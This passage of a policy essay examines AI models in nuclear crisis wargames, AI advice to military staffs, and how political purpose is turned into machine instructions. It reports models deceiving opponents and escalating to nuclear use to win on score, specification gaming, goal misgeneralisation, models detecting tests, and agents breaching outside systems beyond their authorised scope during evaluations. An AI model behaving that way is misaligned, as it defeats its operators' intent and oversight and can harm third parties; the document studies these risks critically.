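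Payne also added accidents to the games. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would push the action one to three rungs higher, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. In his prompts, Payne suggested that the models consider telling the opponent that an action was accidental, but none did, and models treated the other side's accidents as deliberate aggression.

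### How often they threatened and used nuclear weapons

Press accounts disagree about what happened in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for signalling, while HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* uses it for firing at least one nuclear weapon. In Payne's paper, the percentage matches two results. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side crossed the threshold that Payne labels tactical nuclear use in 20 games. At least one side made nuclear signals in all 21 games, and at least one reached the level of threatening strategic strikes in 16.

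The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high, because Payne counted every choice at or above a limited nuclear strike on the ladder, and two of the higher options, "Strategic Nuclear Threat" and "Final Nuclear Warning", describe threats and preparations. He mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even with a small correction, nuclear use was common. Claude crossed the threshold in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

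Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice, and Claude never reached it.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that gave ground, not even a symbolic concession, and not even when it was losing. Models did return their forces to the starting line 45 times, in about 7 per cent of all choices. That is withdrawal in the ordinary sense of the word, so Payne's conclusion that no model chose accommodation or withdrawal is a little too strong.

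The threats seldom worked, either. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that crossed the threshold for use. (Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, his own summary for general readers, gives the 25 per cent for nuclear use alone, which doesn't match the paper.)

Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, victory went to whoever held more territory. The ranking of the models was almost the reverse in the two groups. These are the wins against other models, leaving out the games that each model played against itself:

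| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

Claude won the open-ended games by escalating steadily and deceiving its opponents. At low levels of violence its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. At higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 mostly said it would show restraint and then did, so the others learned that they could safely escalate against it. It behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In one, it held back for most of 18 turns and then ordered a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes on the nineteenth, just after Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold.

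The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and some of their instructions strongly encouraged the use of nuclear weapons, so the deadlines may not fully explain why a peaceful model became violent. In the first-strike scenario, the leader was told that success required decisive nuclear action, and in the scenario about the plot against the government, that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. There were also few games, so two or three different results would have changed the percentages a lot.

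### Weighing the stake, or playing the score

According to Clausewitz, a government should fight a smaller war for a smaller prize. GPT-5.2 did this to some extent, escalating less for minerals than for survival, but it still used nuclear weapons for a mining concession. In its two mineral races, its highest actions were a limited nuclear strike and a campaign of several strikes. When the survival of its government or country was at stake, its highest actions ranged from such a campaign to full-scale war, though the top of that range resulted from accidents. On the last turn of one mineral race, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It gave no reason why the minerals were worth that danger.

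Suppose winning is worth *V*, and a nuclear strike would raise the chance of winning by *d* and do harm *C*. A leader who weighs the expected gain against the harm should strike only if *d* × *V* is greater than *C*. Payne's rules made winning the only goal and left out most of *C*. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't lower either side's score. The rules also favoured first use, because a threat against cities gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

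The two leaders also could not make peace by treaty. A game could end only in a knockout, a surrender, mutual destruction or when time ran out. If Maren and Tolvia had played by these rules, Maren would have gained points for holding Sker but none for accepting Ostrand's guarantee of passage. A model that gave up the landing because the guarantee made it unnecessary would have been recorded as the loser.

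The models tracked the territorial balance closely. Before its campaign of tactical strikes, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was "losing on the only victory metric (territory)". A person who badly wanted to win the game might have done the same, so the high rate of nuclear use isn't good evidence that the models thought the prize was worth a nuclear war.

There is some evidence that the models brought other considerations to the game. In one first-strike scenario, Claude read that the side that hesitated would be annihilated. It noted that its intelligence was only moderately reliable, returned its forces to the starting line and eventually won without having struck first at the outset. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly stated that it wanted to recover territory while avoiding nuclear use, although nothing in the scoring required that restraint. Payne suspects that the preference comes from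 reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, but he can't confirm this from outside the company.

Payne calls GPT-5.2's play in open-ended games "pathologically passive", and it lost every one of those games against another model. But when GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about watching allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, and one side lost a little territory. This counts as a stalemate in the tournament, but a government with cities to protect might well consider it the best result of all 21 games.

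*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a scenario with most of the complications removed. A model advises a nuclear-armed country competing over a fictional resource with a country that has only conventional forces, and the prompt says that the leadership expects a win. The model makes only the last move, after nine rounds of rising tension. A nuclear launch wipes out the opponent, which can't retaliate. In one version, the model's side controls 55 per cent of the resource against the opponent's 10 per cent and will win whether or not it launches.

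Touchent ran this version 30 times in English with each of nine models. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Opus also never launched when the two sides were level, but it launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing. It apparently launched only when victory required it, which is better than launching regardless, but it seldom gave up victory to avoid destroying a country.

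The prompt didn't mention casualties and presented the decision as a move in a board game, partly because several models refuse to answer a direct question about launching. People also destroy countries in board games, and this isn't taken as evidence of how they would govern. The effect of language is harder to explain away. Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 per cent to zero when the same scenario was given in Japanese. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. The resource was worth the same in both languages, so if Sonnet was judging its worth, the judgement wasn't stable.

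Jensen and colleagues removed the score and asked eight models for a recommendation in 76 escalation scenarios written by specialists in international relations. The models could advise against escalating, or recommend threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent.

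GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which allows a rough comparison:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it crossed into nuclear use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, no deadline | Lead a country in a contest for territory | 17% of games |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, deadline | Lead a country that must hold more territory by a fixed turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Advise a country that is already winning | 100% of answers |
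| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options, with no score | Under 2% of answers |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to escalate, while a single question offers only one. The scenarios also differed, and Touchent had GPT-5.2 reason only briefly before answering. Still, it is hard to see one settled attitude to nuclear weapons in these rates. What GPT-5.2 treats as success seems to depend in large part on how the task is set up. If so, an official who writes the prompt for a cabinet's AI adviser could unintentionally change what it treats as worth a war, and ministers who read only the recommendation wouldn't notice.

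The models often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use on some runs and something milder on others. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was also higher when the model was advising North Korea (31 per cent) than when it was advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

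Fixed lists of options can also prevent a model from giving a political answer it would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their arms-control questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. Payne's ladder also left out that kind of bargain, so the models in his games may have made no concessions partly because they could only concede without getting anything in return.

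### What a game without people can show

Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming specialist at Berkeley, say in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that calling these experiments wargames is a category error. A wargame puts people under pressure so that researchers can study how they reason, and the discussion afterwards, when players explain themselves, is an essential part of it. Language models playing each other produce data about language models, and Panda and Reddie don't think this data reveals much about how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis.

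They are right about that, and Payne presents his work mainly as a study of machine psychology. But anyone deciding whether a cabinet should consult a model needs data about models. The objection is a reason not to use the 21 games to predict a war between governments run by people, but they could still help show what a model might recommend. The scoring problem does weaken them for that purpose.

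Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalate because of the texts they are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to stop a war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would learn the threats without these doubts. Panda and Reddie therefore want strategists to write more about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is nuclear war.

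This is plausible, and it fits one of Jensen's results well, since public statements contain many nuclear threats and the models recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons far more often than using them. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Payne's three models presumably learned from many of the same books and still played very differently, and GPT-5.2 changed how it played once it had a deadline.

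Leo Keay offers a more hopeful reading in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a guest article for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London. He argues that Payne's abstract scenarios offer little insight into real escalation, and describes his own simulations, including one of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. He gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, required it to weigh escalation against restraint, and ran the process hundreds of times. A side tended to turn to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its survival was in danger. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or coercive bargaining.

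Keay takes this as support for using models to map how a crisis could unfold, with people making the decisions. He says his exercises with human players reached similar conclusions about when nuclear use is most likely. That agreement is weaker evidence because the model had been given lessons from wargames beforehand and may have been repeating what people had already concluded. His results suggest that models don't always fight until one side is defeated when they are told to compare the drawbacks of their options and the rules allow a war to end without a winner. The article gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much difference these changes made.

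These findings all concern specific model versions. Companies have since replaced the three that Payne tested. The studies by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues, both from August 2026, included some later versions, but stronger models have come out since. Assuming that these stronger models are either safer or more dangerous would be unwise. In Touchent's tests, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in 10 per cent of runs when its side was losing, and the much more capable Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent, but Opus was the more restrained of the two when the sides were level.

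### Models on a human staff

A government is more likely to consult a model than to put one in charge, so it also matters what people do with the advice. Some evidence comes from exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game set in the Pacific in which one team could use Donovan, a military system from Scale AI that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. (Scale AI's researchers also co-wrote the benchmark with Jensen.)

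The organisers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start, but the players asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound, but about half an hour into play they discovered that it ignored the limits on their resources. One player defended it anyway, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call this anchoring, meaning that people stick to a first suggestion even after they have reason to drop it. They say it delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

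In the other exercise, army strategists in training drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so anchoring isn't inevitable. But the person running the exercise noticed that neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which is surely relevant to a crisis with China. Wilcox and Metcalf blame the machine's inability to reason by abduction, though the students missed Taiwan too, and nothing in the scenario or their papers mentioned it. A simpler lesson is that a model that works only from what its users provide may overlook the same things they do.

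Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal. They observed two exercises, and GPT-4o was already an old model when they published. But anchoring is mostly a human tendency, and a better model wouldn't necessarily cure it. It could be especially harmful combined with the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues measured. A staff that asks a model once about a crisis and anchors on the reply may defend a nuclear threat that the model wouldn't have recommended if asked again.

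## Turning a political purpose into instructions for a machine

Admirals and their staffs turn the war aims of Maren's cabinet into a few pages of orders for the flotilla off Sker, and officers at each level below add detail. Armies have long tried to word such orders so that subordinates can serve the purpose even when the plan fails, and they rely on those subordinates to fill in a great deal. A machine can receive its instructions as a stored description of a target, a number to maximise or, more recently, ordinary sentences, and each form can fail to convey the purpose in a different way.

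### What a subordinate adds to an order

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result. For the blockade, the intent might be to stop supplies from reaching Sker for a month, so that the garrison gives up and Tolvia prefers a treaty to losing the island. It might also include keeping other countries out of the conflict and leaving the port fit to hand back. If fog ruins the planned patrol lines, a captain who has read this statement can devise another arrangement that serves the same purpose.

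Mission command is the practice of giving subordinates a task and its purpose while leaving the method to them. It developed in the Prussian army, where Moltke was one of its main advocates. He wanted generals to give their subordinates much the same freedom that he demanded from politicians, because a detailed order could be wrong by the time it arrived. The US Army now claims mission command as its own method. Army captain Theo Lipsky points out in an essay for the Modern War Institute that, under American doctrine, mission command is meant to draw on "subordinate ingenuity" as well as speed up decisions. It depends on trust and shared understanding, and Lipsky thinks that leaders close to the fighting notice small things that nobody at headquarters can see.

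Rules of engagement limit this freedom. They are orders that set when, where, against whom and how force may be used. Maren's might require two warnings before a patrol boat fires, keep the flotilla out of Ostrand's waters and reserve any attack on the Tolvian mainland for the cabinet. Some rules restate the law, and others are stricter for political reasons. During the Korean War, the American government barred its pilots from bombing the airfields in China that enemy fighters flew from, because it didn't want a war with China itself. Pilots resented this, and some senior officials still dislike such rules. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on "stupid rules of engagement". But for a pilot near the Chinese border, the ban on bombing those airfields was probably the only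 part of his orders that reflected the wish for a limited war.

Even intent and rules together leave most things out. Maren's captains already know that Ostrand's ports matter to the grain trade, so it isn't in their orders. A captain can see that people waving shirts from a boat probably aren't on a supply run. If he hears on the radio that Ostrand has offered to guarantee passage, he can guess that the purpose of the blockade is changing, hold fire and ask. He can also tell the admiral that an order makes no sense.

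Subordinates' additions to their orders can also go badly wrong. In 1972 the US Air Force removed General John Lavelle from command of its operations in Vietnam. The rules let his pilots strike air defences in North Vietnam only when these fired at them or were about to. Lavelle had ordered planned strikes, and some crews had reported enemy fire that never happened. Recordings that emerged decades later show President Nixon privately approving a looser reading of the rules in February 1972, after Lavelle's strikes had begun. A machine that followed the written rules would have done what the government had told Congress it was doing, but not what the president privately wanted. Whoever writes a machine's instructions has to decide which of the two is the political purpose, a question that people can conveniently leave vague with a human subordinate.

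### A stored description of the target

An officer has to turn the political purpose into features that a sensor can measure. A set of these features that triggers an attack is called a target profile. For some naval mines, the profile is the sound and magnetic field of a large ship. For Maren's drone, it could be a boat between eight and fifteen metres long, moving towards Sker at over twelve knots at night, with no identification signal.

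The advantage of this is that the drone can't reinterpret its instructions and its behaviour is fairly easy to predict and test. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, an article for the online magazine War on the Rocks, Dan Summers (2026) calls automated air defence the closest precedent for AI in targeting. Such systems complete an attack without anyone's help, but only under narrow conditions that people set beforehand.

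A profile can fail by matching something it was not meant to match. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, describes how American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, killing three aircrew. British investigators found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. Everyone involved agreed on the batteries' purpose, so a better profile or a working identification signal would have helped.

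The boat with the Ostrand sailors is a harder problem because it did fit the profile. No sensor on the drone could detect the crew's nationality, and even if one could, an officer would have had to foresee that nationality mattered.

Armed forces can reduce the problem by using a profile only for a short time and in simple surroundings. Six hours in an empty stretch of water leaves little time for the politics to change, but for a month in a busy strait, the officer would have to foresee a month of diplomacy. Navies and fishermen still find live mines in the Baltic from both world wars, decades after the reasons for laying them ceased to apply.

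### A number to maximise

A numerical objective gives a machine more freedom. People tell it what to count, and it searches for the plan that produces the highest count. It may find plans that no officer would have thought of, but it may also raise the count in ways that don't help the people who chose it. A proxy objective is a measurable target that stands in for what people want, and a machine can meet it without achieving what they want.

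Suppose Tolvia has anti-ship missile launchers along the strait, and Maren's staff asks planning software for a plan to destroy as many as possible. Plan A would destroy 40, but some are next to a port where Ostrand's ships load, so the plan carries a 30 per cent risk that Ostrand enters the war. Plan B avoids the launchers near the port, destroys 25 and carries a 2 per cent risk. The cabinet sets the value *w* of a destroyed launcher at 1 and would count Ostrand's entry as a loss of 100. If a plan destroys *L* launchers and the probability that Ostrand enters is *p*, the plan's political value is *wL* − 100*p*.

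At the cabinet's value of *w* = 1, plan A is worth 40 − 30 = 10 and plan B is worth 25 − 2 = 23. Software that counts only launchers picks A, even if it works properly and counts correctly. Plan B would still be better if the harm from Ostrand's entry were set at any figure above about 54, instead of 100.

The obvious fix is to give the software the whole formula, and it then picks B. A week later, peace talks open. Tolvia offers to withdraw its launchers under a treaty, and each one that Maren destroys now makes it harder for Tolvia's government to keep negotiating, so a destroyed launcher counts as −1. Plan A is now worth −70 and plan B −27, while doing nothing is worth 0. The software still recommends B and gives its value as 23, because its weights, which were correct when the cabinet approved them, are out of date.

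They could have changed in the other direction as well. If Tolvia had been about to fire on the grain fleet, each launcher might have been worth 2, and the riskier plan would have come out slightly ahead:

| Situation | Worth of one destroyed launcher | Plan A | Plan B | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on the grain fleet expected | 2 | **50** | 48 | 0 |
| As the cabinet first judged it | 1 | 10 | **23** | 0 |
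| Peace talks open | −1 | −70 | −27 | **0** |

Both plans destroy the same number of launchers in every row, with the same risk that Ostrand joins in. Better sensors wouldn't reveal which row Maren is in.

A fixed limit, such as a ban on any plan with more than a 5 per cent risk of bringing Ostrand into the war, doesn't solve this, because the machine would choose B both before and after talks open. An instruction to stop when talks open would work if someone thought of it in time. But Tolvia could then protect its launchers by announcing talks whenever they were in danger, so somebody has to judge whether the offer is serious.

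Targeting software in use today shows officers figures that are much easier to obtain. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user of the Pentagon's main targeting software picks a target and compares ways to strike it by time, distance and fuel. An officer has to remember on his own to consider a neutral country's reaction. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports that the US Air Force would like AI to let it hit 1,000 targets an hour, an average of under four seconds for each decision. A hundred officers working in parallel would have a more reasonable six minutes for each decision, but the goal would still be a number of targets hit.

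#### Body counts in Vietnam

American officials used a proxy objective in Vietnam. Their political aim was a South Vietnam that could survive without a communist government. The war had no front line whose movement could show progress. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, senior officials set numerical goals for General William Westmoreland, the American commander. One was to inflict losses as fast as the enemy could replace them. Units therefore had to report how many enemies they had killed, and officers' careers came to depend partly on that count.

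The reports became unreliable because soldiers guessed, counted the same bodies twice and listed dead civilians as enemy fighters. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, 61 per cent of those who replied said the body count was often inflated. During Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, an American division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only about 750 weapons. The army's inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead were civilians.

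Even an accurate body count would have misled the Americans. About 200,000 North Vietnamese men reached military age every year. Pentagon analysts also found that the communist side started most of the fighting, so it could limit its losses by fighting less. The count also didn't measure whether villagers would support the government in Saigon, and killing their relatives made them less likely to.

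Better sensors might have prevented the false reports, but the Americans would still have been measuring the wrong thing. Sensors also produce new false reports once the enemy learns what they detect. American forces also scattered sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to find North Vietnamese supplies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that this expensive project was "at best, mildly successful" and that the enemy easily fooled it.

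The comparison with software isn't exact, because software has no career to protect. But the generals in Kinnard's survey knew the count was bad, though few said so at the time. A machine that has the count as its goal won't detect this unless its makers have found a way to build in that ability.

Measurement can also correct bad judgement. Philip Morse and George Kimball, American scientists who studied military operations in the Second World War, described a dispute over whether to keep anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships. The guns shot down only about 4 per cent of attacking aircraft, which made them look like a waste. But the aircraft sank about 25 per cent of the ships that didn't fire back and only about 10 per cent of those that did. Ships saved was the right measure because everyone agreed that the purpose was to keep ships afloat, and that purpose didn't change for years. A fixed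 measure is much less suitable for strikes during a negotiation.

#### Could we, and should we

Summers makes a similar criticism of current targeting software. He explains that in British doctrine, a legal adviser says whether a force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser says whether it should. A lawful strike can still anger a third party whose support a settlement needs, split a coalition, or lose an army the trust of local people who had been giving it intelligence. No fixed rule settles whether a force should strike. In Maren, the policy adviser would insist on counting Ostrand's entry, and would notice when destroying a launcher had begun to do more harm than good.

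According to Summers, Maven, running Anthropic's model Claude, helped generate and rank targets in this year's American war with Iran at a pace unimaginable five years earlier. He fears that armies which automate this work carelessly will score "a strategic own goal". He would keep the software, but he wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should stay human and to use the same technology to improve oversight.

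His proposal is hard to apply to large numbers of targets. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets in a day, and striking five of them would do serious political damage. One adviser can think hard about five targets, but somebody first has to find them among the other 995, and the Ostrand boat looked like all the others. Software could help with the search if someone specified what to look for, or if it had enough political knowledge to recognise a sensitive case that nobody had described.

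### Orders in plain language

Language models make the second possibility more realistic, and the American armed forces have started to build systems on them. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Pentagon, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. The memorandum also orders officials to measure how quickly each project deploys its systems and completes an operational cycle, and to seek models without supplier limits on lawful military use.

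Later in January, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, helped launch a $100 million prize for an "orchestrator". Breaking Defense (2026) describes this as an AI mediator that turns one person's plain English into detailed commands for a group of unmanned vehicles. The DIU announcement quotes the general in charge, who wants people to command through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The effects are roughly the desired result in a commander's intent, and the constraints resemble rules of engagement. Purpose isn't on the list, though an operator could add it in a sentence.

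The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June, according to MeriTalk. The department's own announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. It adds that the network doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

Suppose an agent in Maren's navy receives the order "Close the harbour approach for a month without provoking neutral countries." It would have to split this into sub-goals, such as warning boats and attacking those that ignore the warning, and decide what "provoking" means. It could sensibly adopt a rule against firing on neutral-flagged vessels, but that would leave the Tolvian boat with the Ostrand sailors open to attack. A ban on firing at any boat that might carry a neutral citizen would protect the sailors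 but end the blockade, since almost any boat might carry one.

A good captain would look for something in between, or ask. An agent might do the same, because its training text contains a lot about what angers neutral countries. This gives it a large advantage over a target profile or a launcher count, because it can draw on background that nobody wrote into the order. But models also gave different answers when Jensen and colleagues repeated the same crisis question.

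#### Davidovic on who reads the order

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that what makes these agents useful also hands the reading of the order to them. Her concern is mainly with agents that combine data from many sensors or manage a battle. She picks out four features, which would work roughly like this off Sker:

| Feature | What the agent might do | What the officer no longer decides |
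| --- | --- | --- |
| Initiative | Send a second drone to look at an unclear boat, without asking anyone | Which doubtful cases reach a person |
| Interpretation | Read radar tracks, radio intercepts and patrol notes together, and conclude that a boat carries supplies | What the evidence and the order mean |
| Sub-goals | Put sinking boats ahead of warning them when a convoy appears | Which part of the order comes first |
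| Memory | Accept weaker evidence because a similar boat carried ammunition last week | How much proof is enough |

Earlier software also made some choices of this kind, but engineers or training fixed the point at which it had to consult a person. A language-model agent may have to interpret even a written rule about when to ask. Its memory also makes its choices harder to check. If it treats two boats differently when they look the same to an officer, he can't easily tell whether it had more information than he did or made a mistake.

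Davidovic then asks how much human judgement an attack needs at minimum. Proposed international rules call for some form of human judgement, although governments disagree about what it involves. Her answer is that a person's judgement must be part of the ordinary explanation of why a force hit this target and not another. If an agent chose which data to collect, interpreted them and decided how the order applied, its choices make up most of the explanation. She concludes that armed forces can't use such agents for these tasks and still meet the requirement.

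She considers three objections:

- **People exercised judgement when they built and tested the agent.** Davidovic agrees that people needn't decide every step. But when an agent keeps revising its sub-goals to fit new circumstances, she thinks neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain the result well enough.
- **People can supervise the agent while it works.** She takes this more seriously, and accepts that real oversight would satisfy some of those who call for human judgement. But the agent processes too much for a person to follow, so another AI system would have to watch it and do some interpreting of its own. The supervisor would then be judging whether the monitoring worked, which is different from judging whether a boat carries supplies.
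- **A person still approves the strike.** Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but left out a video that supported his alibi. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the officer's selection explains the mistake.

The prosecutor example is persuasive about that case but less persuasive as a general rule, because the police officer left out a decisive fact and most selection of information doesn't. Maren's admiral has always relied on analysts who pass on perhaps one report in a hundred, and nobody concludes that his decisions aren't his own. Davidovic could answer that the analysts are people, so human judgement still explains the attack. That difference matters a great deal for deciding who is responsible.

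Political control requires that whoever reads the cabinet's order interprets it roughly as ministers would, and that the cabinet can find out when this hasn't happened. A stubborn, secretive human analyst meets neither requirement. A machine agent might meet the first, and tests could show how well. The second is harder to meet because the agent may make thousands of small choices in a night, and no minister or admiral can question it about more than a few. Davidovic's argument seems strongest on this second requirement.

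She acknowledges that it's unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents, and that there is no public evidence that a language model is at the centre of Lattice, the commercial battle-management system she uses as her main example. She thinks a ban is unrealistic and instead wants new testing methods, limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome, and parts of the control software that no language model interprets.

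The last of these would be fairly easy to apply off Sker. Ordinary code could keep the drones inside a fixed area and stop all attacks at noon each day unless an officer renewed the order. Neither limit requires the machine to understand politics. The daily renewal also gives people a regular occasion to ask whether the blockade still serves its purpose, although a tired officer may renew the order out of habit.

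#### One reader for the whole navy

Lipsky sees a different danger to mission command. If every officer consults the same model, their decisions will seem independent but come largely from that model. When forty captains interpret an order themselves, some will misread it in different ways, but most will get it right. If they all rely on one model and its interpretation is wrong, the whole flotilla makes the same mistake at once. The navy could correct a single shared error quickly if anyone noticed it, but Lipsky worries that nobody will, because junior officers may trust the machine over what they can see for themselves.

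The shared reading might also change when the model is replaced. The January strategy calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A new model could interpret "provoking" more narrowly than the old one did, which would change the conduct of the blockade even though neither the cabinet nor the admiral had changed their wording. Staff would have to test each new version on old orders before trusting it with current ones.

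### When the machine pursues a different goal

An agent can also understand an order correctly and still pursue something else. AI researchers use the term "alignment" for the effort to prevent this. CNAS's narrow definition of the term is ensuring that AI systems pursue the objectives people intended. The January strategy accepts some failures of this kind, on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS considers the urgency appropriate but expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on what armed forces can do with AI.

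Its paper distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability. An unreliable system usually improves as it becomes more capable, while a misaligned one can get worse. Suppose better planning software offers Maren a plan C, which destroys 55 launchers but carries a 60 per cent risk that Ostrand enters the war. Software that scores plans by the number of launchers destroyed ranks C above A. By the cabinet's original values, C is worth −5, so the improved software has replaced a poor plan with a harmful one.

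CNAS describes two ways this can begin in training. One is specification gaming, in which a system scores well without doing the task. For example, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by having people watch it through a camera and rate it. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right. A military agent could similarly learn the wrong goal if destroying launchers always went with winning in its exercises. It would seem to understand the purpose of the war until destroying launchers no longer helped to achieve it. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute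 for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of a system that learns to follow existing doctrine and then meets an enemy who fights irregularly. It also warns that such systems may give officers the answers they want, for instance by playing down the likely harm to civilians.

Testing should catch some of this, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. CNAS cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated it might be under test more than 80 per cent of the time in some alignment evaluations, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor. War also creates unfamiliar situations, and enemies try to create more. Companies usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while armed forces need a model to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and support the use of force, but only when someone has authorised it. CNAS acknowledges that the worst behaviour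 has come mostly from contrived experiments.

Since CNAS published its paper in March 2026, developers' own agents have gone beyond the scope their operators had authorised. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber-security evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. None of these agents was fighting a war, and the faulty set-ups partly explain what happened. But the developers presumably understood their models better than most armed forces would, and they still failed to keep them within the authorised scope.

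CNAS recommends exercises that assume the model is working against its operators, to see whether the safeguards would detect and contain it. It also wants agencies to consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that they can use one model to check another. Lipsky suggests testing today's leaders too, by giving them faulty AI in exercises, much as George Marshall gave students bad maps to prepare them for the confusion of combat when he ran the US Army's Infantry School between the world wars. An exercise could also test whether the agent and its officers keep pursuing an outdated purpose. Halfway through, the organisers would introduce a news report mentioning that Ostrand had guaranteed passage, send no new orders, and count how many boats the agent and officers then sank.

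## Human approval of attacks in law and in practice

An officer who approves an attack may be the last person able to stop a machine from carrying out an unlawful attack, or a lawful one that defeats the purpose of the war. Governments have argued for more than a decade about what this approval should involve, but they have paid much more attention to the law than to the purpose of the war.

### Three versions of the human role

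The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have told other governments that "appropriate" is flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the type of fighting. The president's memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive, so this wording may have changed.

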